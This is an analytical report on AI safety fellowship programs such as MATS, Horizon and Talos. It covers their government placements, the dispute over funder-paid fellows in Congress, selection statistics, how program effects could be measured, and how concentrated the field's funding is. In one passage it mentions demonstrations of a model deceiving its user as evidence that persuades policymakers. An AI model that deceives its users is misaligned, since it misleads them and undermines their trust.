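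Kidd suspected that governance research is harder to do well, because it is often unclear what anyone could do with the results, while technical research offers many promising directions. MATS sometimes departs from the ratings to keep a range of subjects in the program, since the committee may be biased. The ratings may also be a poor guide to government hiring. They reflect what experienced researchers think of a research agenda, while a ministry may care more about whether a new employee understands how a regulator works, which a fellow could learn from a modest project.

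Location and competition matter too. Berkeley is a center of technical research, and Kidd pointed out that GovAI, IAPS, RAND and Horizon already specialized in governance when MATS was looking for a niche. US federal agencies generally hire only citizens, which rules out many of MATS's international fellows. MATS is also a charity, which limits its political advocacy. It had spent nothing on advocacy by January 2026, and Kidd wanted it to stay politically neutral.

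Kidd said that slowing the race between AI companies is ultimately a job for governments. He thinks technical research helps them do this, because a demonstration of a model deceiving its user can persuade policymakers, and an evaluation gives them something specific to require. If he is right, MATS influences governments partly through people who never work for one.

### How Horizon and Talos place fellows

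The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy set up in 2022. It takes people at any career stage who know about a technology such as AI or biotechnology, and policy experience is not required. According to a notice at Rutgers, fellows first spend ten weeks in part-time remote training. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full-time. Placements can last up to two years, or six months for junior fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

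Hosts for Horizon fellows include congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that a fellow could spend one year at a think tank and the next in government, or the reverse. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow will work on.

Talos Network's fellowship begins with an eight-week reading group and a one-week summit in Brussels, where fellows meet officials, think tank directors and policy staff from AI companies. Talos then matches the strongest fellows with hosts for paid placements of about six months. It covers the cost, about €20,000 for a junior fellow, so the host gets an extra researcher for free.

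Talos describes these hosts as European institutions, but most are not government bodies. Of the 13 it names, 12 are think tanks or other nonprofits, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The other is OECD.AI, part of an intergovernmental organization. One of the nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk and also funds Talos. Its *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant of $129,000 for the fellowship.

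Talos blames its funding for part of this pattern. Most of its budget has come from Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder, and some European institutions are wary of taking staff whose salaries come entirely from one American donor, or have rules against it. For 2026 Talos therefore tried to raise €200,000 from other donors, mainly for placements in government. It said it was still testing how much the source of the money mattered, but early signs suggested that it did.

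### What the placement figures count

Horizon reported in a 2026 job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, was training and placing another 35 that year, and had a "100% placement rate". Because Horizon finds the hosts and pays the salaries, that rate shows that it found a place for every fellow, but not that anyone would have hired them otherwise.

Where fellows work after their funding ends is a better test. Horizon said in its 2025 call for applications that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time roles in policy and government, though it gave the number of alumni only as "dozens". Founders Pledge's undated profile *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives 100% for policy and public service, a figure that probably dates from when few people had finished. Horizon calls all its placements policy roles, including those at Georgetown University's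 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, so an alumnus who stayed on there would presumably count towards the 90%.

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted 15 Horizon fellows in Congress, nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. That is less than a fifth of the 80 or more fellows Horizon had placed. Others went to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

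Talos says that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. These include jobs at the European Commission and AISI, as well as at more than a dozen think tanks. An earlier funding request on Manifund gave no number but said that many alumni worked at the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Talos also cites a 2025 survey in which AI safety organizations ranked it second in the world as a source of policy staff. The ranking is good evidence of Talos's reputation within the AI safety community, but weak evidence of how governments see it.

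| Program | Date of figure | People covered | Published result | Think tanks included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Autumn 2025 | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | More than 200 at labs, government bodies and nonprofits | Yes |
| GovAI | 2026 | Not stated | Names of government employers | Listed separately |
| ERA | No single date | 27 of more than 200 fellows, chosen by ERA | 4 at public AI institutes | Listed by employer |
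| IAPS | 2024 fellows | Individual fellows | Descriptions of their careers | Listed by employer |
| Horizon, during the fellowship | 2026 | More than 80 fellows | 100% placed | Yes |
| Horizon, after the fellowship | 2025 | "Dozens" of alumni | More than 90% in policy and government | Apparently |
| Talos | 2022–2025 | 83 alumni | 70% in AI policy and safety | Yes |

Horizon pays its fellows for up to two years, which gives them much longer to find a permanent job, and Talos places only some of the people it trains. Because of these differences, Horizon's higher figure (90%, against 70% for Talos) doesn't show that it is the better program.

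### The dispute over fellows in Congress

In the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a license to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

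Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellows' funding a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest or draft laws that might benefit its backers. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows.

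Some AI researchers objected to the fellows' likely priorities. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Raji also expected licensing to protect the largest companies, because few others could meet its conditions.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money Open Philanthropy still provided. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied any financial motive and argued that licensing would cost the largest companies most. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow worked mainly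 on biotechnology.

The case for a financial motive is weak. Moskovitz had promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June. The worry about priorities is more serious. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document doesn't contradict Zwetsloot outright. But a program can end up with like-minded fellows without screening anyone, because people who share the funder's concerns are more likely to hear of it and apply.

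*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described the influence as covert. That overstates it, since Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. It remained unclear how much Open Philanthropy was still paying. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon may have run its own affairs by then, but it still depended heavily on the same donors.

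The Examiner, a conservative outlet, focused mainly on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government. The outlet also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had played a part.

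These cases show that fellows worked on a subject their funders care about, but not that they changed anyone's mind. National security conservatives had their own reasons to want export controls, and a senator who worries about China may well look for a fellow who understands chips. Horizon told the Examiner that hosts direct the fellows' work and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

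In 2026 effective altruism became a target of the Trump administration. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes attacks in September by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon officials, one of whom called the movement's ideology dangerous. The attacks targeted the movement and fears of AI, not fellowships, but they could still make a federal agency hesitate to accept someone whose salary comes from the movement's donors. Some European institutions already hesitate to do so. Horizon's 2026 group was still its largest so far.

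### How older fellowships compare

Outside-funded fellowships existed before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, has run policy fellowships for about 50 years, according to Knowledgespeak. TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows* reports that the nonprofit, which places technologists, had put 123 fellows in congressional offices and committees over ten years. Its 2026 group of 15 advises on subjects including AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Zwetsloot and Levine both mentioned AAAS and TechCongress when defending Horizon.

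In 2023 AAAS sent a special group of six AI fellows to the Senate for a year. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) says they came from universities, federal agencies, and companies including Microsoft, Meta and Google. Heinrich and Rounds each took one, in addition to a Horizon fellow. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for the group, and they had a more direct stake in AI law than a foundation does, so Stretton's rule would count against the AAAS fellows at least as strongly as against Horizon's.

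A bigger difference is that Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, also supports think tanks that work on AI. It had granted $97 million to CSET, which it funded almost entirely, and in spring 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. A Senate aide who wants a second opinion on a Horizon fellow's advice may call one of these think tanks and reach another expert with the same funder. Both think tanks say that donors don't influence their conclusions, and CSET says that some of its researchers focus on present harms. Still, sources of advice that seem independent can start from the same assumptions, and the aide may not know it.

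Older institutions have begun to train people in AI safety policy. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, received 3,700 applications for its latest fellowship, according to its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). The fellows develop detailed policy proposals on subjects such as how the government should evaluate AI models. If more programs like this open, government offices could find AI specialists without relying on Horizon or GovAI.

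### Expertise or influence?

The Senate Commerce Committee's Horizon fellow is a good example of a placement that spreads expertise. The fellow worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports chip manufacturing and scientific research. After seeing the fellow's work, the committee hired them full-time, and from then on they answered only to the committee.

A fellow's background also matters. Joseph Keller, one of the early fellows listed on an Open Philanthropy page, had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and had then represented the American Psychological Association in Washington. He was placed at the Brookings Institution, a long-established think tank. Someone with this experience brings knowledge of government into the field and is unlikely to depend on the AI safety community for contacts. By contrast, if a GovAI alumnus took a Horizon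 placement at CSET, the same funder would have supported the training, the salary and the host.

Influence is the greater concern when a fellow works on rules that the funder wants and nobody else in the office can judge the advice. Blumenthal's fellow could have been in this position, but his office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Disclosure would help outsiders notice such cases, but it would do less for an office that knows who pays the fellow and can't tell whether the technical argument is sound.

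Most congressional offices still lack that knowledge. In 2023 Zwetsloot hoped these offices would one day have permanent experts and no longer need programs like Horizon. But Irwin (2026) reported in the AI newsletter *Transformer* that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Personal staff usually handle several subjects and get their technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, is not on the committees that handle most major AI legislation. He is now recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff, which lets him choose the person himself.

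## Why do alumni end up where they do, and how much is due to the programs?

Alumni often find jobs through people who already know their work. AI safety organizations have few senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they rely on recommendations from researchers they trust, and a fellow's mentor can provide one. No one knows how many alumni would have reached the same jobs without a program. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part.

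### Who gets in

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, up from 878 for winter 2024–25, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. With so many applicants, mentors can pick people who are already close to the field.

MATS asked summer 2026 applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors chose 15.1% of the top fifth for an offer or a place on the waiting list, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. Shared beliefs may not explain the whole gap, since capable applicants are probably also better at working out the expected answer. Applicants who listed more kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programs, were about as likely to be chosen as those who listed fewer.

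Contacts in the field made a larger difference. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors chose 19.6% of the 250 applicants with at least one referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Mentors chose 11.3% of applicants with a referee who was an academic in AI or machine learning. People with a referee in AI safety have usually done some relevant work, so the reference itself accounts for only part of their advantage.

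Knowing an applicant personally could also outweigh a low score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 applicants trained by Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda. Mentors chose 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all experimental-track applicants who reached the last stage. Eight of the 13 had failed the scoring stage. Nanda runs a separate selection process alongside MATS's, so he probably picked some of the eight himself.

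Many fellows therefore have ties to the community before they start. If they later work for an employer linked to it, the program may have led them there, or they may have been heading there already.

### Mentors and projects

In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd called mentors, rather than fellows, MATS's main client. Mentors volunteer their time, and Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. MATS can't make mentors take anyone they don't want, but it can choose among mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit 80.

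Mentors work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among other places, and some, like Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, run organizations they founded after MATS. So a fellow's first close contact may be at a frontier lab, in government or at an alumni-founded organization, depending on which mentor chose them. Fellows also meet other people through the program, and in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median fellow reported making five professional connections and finding five potential collaborators.

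The project matters too, because it determines what a fellow can show an employer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) sorted the projects of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme to see which topics the field was betting on. MATS focuses mainly on experiments. Of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026, 107 had chosen the experimental track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 computing infrastructure, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants could choose several tracks.

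Someone who has spent three months testing language models has a good work sample for a lab's safety team or an organization like Apollo, but the project is little evidence of whether they could draft a regulation. Mentors in winter 2023–24 thought 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team and 16% could found a new AI safety organization.

### What employers look for

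In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and grantmakers. One conclusion was that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. MATS benefits from that conclusion, and it chose the organizations. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, summarized his impressions and did not count answers, and fewer of the interviews were about governance.

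The main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. An organization may have the money to hire five junior researchers but nobody with time to guide them. It then looks for people who can work almost independently from the start, and it can't tolerate many mistakes. Interviewees said that the best evidence was having worked with a candidate or a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students.

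This way of hiring makes sense for each employer, but it also keeps people in the network. A recommendation from a well-known alignment researcher is valuable to a Berkeley nonprofit whose director knows that researcher's standards, but a ministry official or a professor in another field may never have heard of the researcher. Alumni therefore have the greatest advantage with employers who know their mentor, even if their skills would be equally useful elsewhere.

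Some interviewees wanted to observe candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, which they found too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research.

Frontier labs have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers build the successful ones into products. An engineer who makes a model less likely to give harmful answers must also avoid making it worse at programming, following instructions or getting facts right. This usually takes years of software engineering experience, and people outside the lab can't practice it because it depends on the lab's own systems. Labs therefore fill most of the engineering jobs with engineers they already employ. Fellows have a better chance at the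 research jobs, particularly if they know a specialty such as evaluations. Some larger organizations had enough staff to supervise newcomers, but internal headcount limits kept the organizations from hiring.

In governance, interviewees said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, for example which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learned this mainly by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Horizon and Talos already do this, unlike research fellowships that end with a policy paper.

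Most technical organizations wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But a majority expected that, within two years, people who could develop new agendas would become more valuable as AI took over more of the routine work. They also found that experienced engineers got more out of AI agents, because they noticed when the agents' code was badly designed. If these organizations are right, the capable junior researchers that fellowships usually produce will have a harder time finding jobs.

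### More fellows than jobs

Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. One year's fellows would therefore equal at least half of the existing workforce, and might outnumber it.

They won't all look for jobs at once. Some are students who will return to their degrees, some will do another fellowship, and the estimate may count people twice if they did two programs in the same year. But even if only half of them wanted a job in the field and the field employed 3,000 people, it would have to grow by at least a third in a year to take them all, not counting replacements for people who leave.

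This comparison doesn't prove that there are too few jobs, because it leaves out the number of openings. Thomas-Walters had seen no public test of whether the field is short of people or of places for them. A test could check how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise the same job, and how many people apply for each one.

Some jobs are hard to fill. Żurek found shortages of research managers, grantmakers and experienced operations staff. Żurek also cited an analysis of the job board run by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, in which nearly half of the positions at AI labs required information security skills. Most fellowships select and train researchers, so they do little to fill these vacancies. Organizations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the community, but for work such as managing a fellowship they usually want someone who already knows the field.

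A surplus of junior researchers would help explain why so many alumni do another fellowship, live on grants or start their own organizations. It could also push people out of the network. Kidd notes that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or company, but AI safety has few second-tier employers. Kidd thinks the best option for many people who are turned away from the field is a doctorate in computer science or an ordinary technology job. Those who stay interested in AI safety may work with more outsiders than alumni who got the jobs they wanted do.

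### Visas and location

In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former fellow describes applying to every open fellowship while living in South Africa. After several rejections they got into MATS, resigned from their job the following Monday, and told their landlady they would leave in six weeks. Someone who has given up a job and a home in this way has good reason to look for their next job near Berkeley or London, where they now know people.

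Foreign alumni may be able to stay only if they find an employer who will sponsor a visa. That favors large companies over small nonprofits, and it makes remote research on a grant attractive to people who have to go home. Citizenship rules exclude many fellows from government jobs. Żurek points out that some of these jobs also require a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, and that American and European policy work mostly takes place in Washington and Brussels.

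### What alumni credit

In its 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* lists how often they named each benefit:

| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the analysis, alumni named connections and a stronger résumé most often, and skills less often. But in its own table, skills rank first and connections third. MATS repeated the mistake in a summary of several analyses.

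A weaker version of the claim is true, since résumés, connections and references together account for 75 of the 126 mentions, compared with 32 for skills. But this compares three answers combined with one, and some alumni may have chosen all three. Like any voluntary alumni survey, this one also has response bias.

The difference between skills and connections matters for isolation because skills are useful to almost any employer, while a mentor's reference is most useful where people know the mentor. Judging by the counts, alumni seem to value both. If connections had dominated the counts, MATS would probably be mainly helping people move around within its own network. Fellows in winter 2023–24 also reported modest gains in skill. On a ten-point scale, they rated their improvement at 1.5 points for depth of technical skills, 1.9 for breadth of knowledge and 1.35 for research taste (the ability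 to recognize which questions are worth pursuing).

### What placement rates leave out

A program's effect is the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it. A retention rate of 80% includes alumni who would have worked on AI safety anyway. That group could be large for MATS, because it admits people who already have contacts in the field and care about its problems.

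In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding in the report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program. That is a reasonable worry, but someone willing to work unpaid may still fail to find a mentor, and might have lost a year looking for one.

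Alumni can estimate what would have happened without the programs. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a category that groups people who had real doubts with people who were nearly certain. Another 10% said that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Jesse Hoogland thought that the research agenda at Timaeus would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. These are informed guesses, and someone who got a good job after a program may give it too much credit.

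Kidd says MATS mainly tries to help people already interested in AI safety progress faster, because researchers take a long time to train and few people can train them. Kidd describes the realistic alternative as applying for a grant, moving to a city with other researchers, and hoping that a mentor answers an email. Kidd also argues that people with a better offer would take it, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a permanent job. This suggests that most fellows had no better offer when they started, but it doesn't show how long they would have had to wait for one.

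If a program gets someone a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the field gains little. This probably happens fairly often in junior research because so many fellows are looking for work. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. Even if another candidate was just as good, the program may have saved the employer time by finding and testing people in advance.

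Of the 17 programs in the audit, which included MATS, ERA, Talos, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship, only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp had commissioned and published an outside assessment, which warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might not have needed it. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. Those investigations may be good evidence for the funder, but nobody else can check them.

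### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed getting into a program. Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which can be used when a score decides who is admitted. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so if their later careers differ sharply, admission is the likely cause.

MATS used such a score in summer 2026. An AI model graded each application to the experimental track, and MATS combined the grades, as MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* explains:

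score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*

*R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical ability and *S* for soft skills. Half of *T* came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS reduced *R* by 15% if an applicant's experience was only loosely related to the projects they wanted, and by 40% if it was distant. An applicant with a research grade of 3 would earn 1.5 points for research if their experience was directly relevant, and 0.9 if it came from a distant field.

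About 600 applicants advanced to the last stage on this score, but small differences in it are unreliable. Information from applications to three earlier programs explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows' work. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but many individual ratings moved by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two researchers who did best was first rated "below average".

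The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison would work. Researchers look up 200 applicants 18 months after the decision:

| | Just above the cutoff | Just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted to the program | 10 | 0 |
| Working on AI safety 18 months later | 43 | 40 |

The difference between the groups is only three people. But only ten of those above the cutoff took part, so if the program caused the difference, it changed the careers of three of those ten. In general,

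effect on those admitted = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in admission rates,

which here is 3% ÷ 10%, or 30 percentage points.

Suppose that eight of the ten fellows in this example work on AI safety, so the program could advertise a retention rate of 80%. Among the people below the cutoff, 40% are in the field, and a simple comparison would suggest that the program raised the rate by 40 percentage points. A better estimate is 30 points, because five of the ten fellows would have been in the field anyway. Their expected rate without the program was 50% rather than 40% because mentors had chosen people who were more likely than other applicants to stay.

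An admission rate of 10% just above the cutoff is realistic. About 16% of everyone who reached the last stage in summer 2026 received an offer. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* implies that mentors chose or waitlisted 15 of the 117 people (13%) in the lowest-scoring fifth of those it covers.

The method is very imprecise with so few admissions. If each group has 100 people, chance could easily move the three-point difference by 14 points in either direction. Dividing by 10% increases that margin to more than 130 points, so the study couldn't distinguish a very helpful program from a harmful one. To have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group, far more than applied to MATS in total.

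Researchers would also have to exclude applicants who advanced for reasons other than their score. In the experimental track, 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants reached the last stage, some because they did very well on a coding test and others because an AI model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. Applicants could also have come through another track. Researchers would then need to find the cutoff MATS used. MATS gives it as 0.00 in one analysis, which can't be correct, because the 892 people it rejected at that stage had an average score of 1.78.

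A comparison at the end of the selection process would lose far less precision. Besides the 126 people with offers for summer 2026, mentors put 63 on the waiting list. If nearly everyone with an offer accepted and few people got in from the waiting list, the two groups' admission rates would differ by close to 100 percentage points. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the 60 people who narrowly got an offer and 60% of 60 on the waiting list later worked on AI safety. The difference would be 20 points, give or take 16, and with ten selections of this size the margin would shrink to about 5. But mentors would have ranked people after interviews and work tests, so those on the waiting list may have been weaker candidates, and the comparison would probably overstate the program's effect somewhat.

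Both comparisons are also complicated by rejected applicants who keep trying. Some go to Pivotal or ERA instead, and more than a quarter of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. The comparisons would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best fellowship, or of getting in a year earlier. That is useful to a donor choosing between programs, but it could make fellowships in general look less effective than they are.

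To learn about isolation, researchers would also have to record where people worked. If applicants who got in and those who didn't stayed in the field at the same rate, but more of the first group worked at community-linked nonprofits and more of the second at universities, the program would have had a clear effect on where people worked but none on retention. Public profiles contain most of this information. Thomas-Walters notes that programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores. An 18-month follow-up of the summer 2026 applicants would not be possible until late 2027.

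### Objections, and studies of rejected applicants

Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that a camp of 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would not compare those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to people near the cutoff. Neither side has data on this. A funder could use such a study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it wouldn't settle whether the program should exist.

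Another commenter proposed choosing fellows at random from among the best applicants for one round, which would give much clearer results. Kidd, who expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, was reluctant because a lottery could waste the best mentors' time on weaker fellows and because Kidd can't make volunteers accept people they didn't choose. Kidd added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up people MATS has already turned away.

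The closest study Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism is Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), which surveyed attendees of the movement's EAGx conferences and compared them with others over time. The conferences choose whom to admit, but the study didn't use those decisions to form its groups. Outside the movement, economists and sociologists have used cutoffs to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, which choose among applicants much as a fellowship does. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit, and plans to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

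## Are alumni cut off from researchers outside the community?

Most alumni who stay in AI safety probably depend on the community for money, even if they work with people outside it. Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of MATS's cash donations in 2025 and is also the main funder of several nonprofits in the field. There is less evidence on who alumni work with, because the largest study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics does not identify which researchers are alumni.

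### Who pays for the programs and the employers

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totaling $20.9 million for 2025. Of this, $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The next largest donor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), gave $450,000.

In 2024 Coefficient Giving's share was lower, at 65% of $6.2 million. But another $1.5 million of that total came from BERI, which had held MATS's funds before MATS became a separate charity. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had supported an early cohort through BERI, so some of the $1.5 million was probably its money too. If all of it was, its 2024 share was 89%. AI companies mostly give MATS computing credits, and their largest gift with a stated value was $120,000 from OpenAI.

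Tarbell, the fellowship for journalists, has similar backers. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo each gave $10,000. Manifund cautions that the database uses guesses for funders that don't report their donations, but most of Tarbell's total comes from a few large, individually listed grants.

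The research nonprofits where alumni might work next often rely on the same funder. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, lists the larger donations it has received since 2022 in *Funders*. These total about $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, one of the main employers MATS names.

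An organization that lists several funders may still depend mostly on one. FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit, had five principal supporters in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the text of a single three-year, $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving that September.

| Organization | Donations covered | Total | From Coefficient Giving |
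|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2024 | $6.2 million | 65%, or up to 89% with money passed on by BERI |
| MATS | 2025 | $20.9 million | 96% |
| Tarbell | 2022–2026 | $26.0 million | 89% |
| Epoch AI | 2022–2026, larger donations | $50.1 million | 96% |
| FAR.AI | Commitments made in 2025 | More than $30 million | Most |
| METR | Names of supporters only | Not stated | Not named |

METR, which tests what AI agents can do on their own, is the main exception. It received about $17 million through a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. Some of its donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, belong to the community.

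METR's staff have closer ties to the community than its donors do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI researcher, and later hired people from Coefficient Giving and other community organizations. Alumni who join METR therefore have a source of income that is more independent of the community, but many of their colleagues come from it.

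### How concentrated the field's funding is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million (72%). Its forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with $1 billion (54%) from Coefficient Giving. The totals are rough because some money appears twice, for example when one funder gives through another.

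The fall in Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 54% would make the field less dependent on one funder, but the bulletin's forecast depends partly on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not by November published a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June. Without the $250 million, Coefficient Giving's expected share would be 62%. Separate funders can also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

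Alumni and mentors make some of the smaller funding decisions themselves. Manifund has regrantors decide how to give away its donors' money, and its first ten for 2025 included Hobbhahn, Neel Nanda and Thomas Larsen. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Apollo received $335,000 in 2023 from three regrantors, including Hobbhahn's former mentor, Evan Hubinger.

Someone who finishes MATS, lives on a grant and then joins Redwood may have had three sources of income funded by the same donor. If that donor changed its priorities, the person's training program, grantmaker and employer could all lose money at about the same time. Researchers also have a reason to choose projects that this donor will understand and like. Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This helps grantees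 who need money quickly, but fewer people review each decision.

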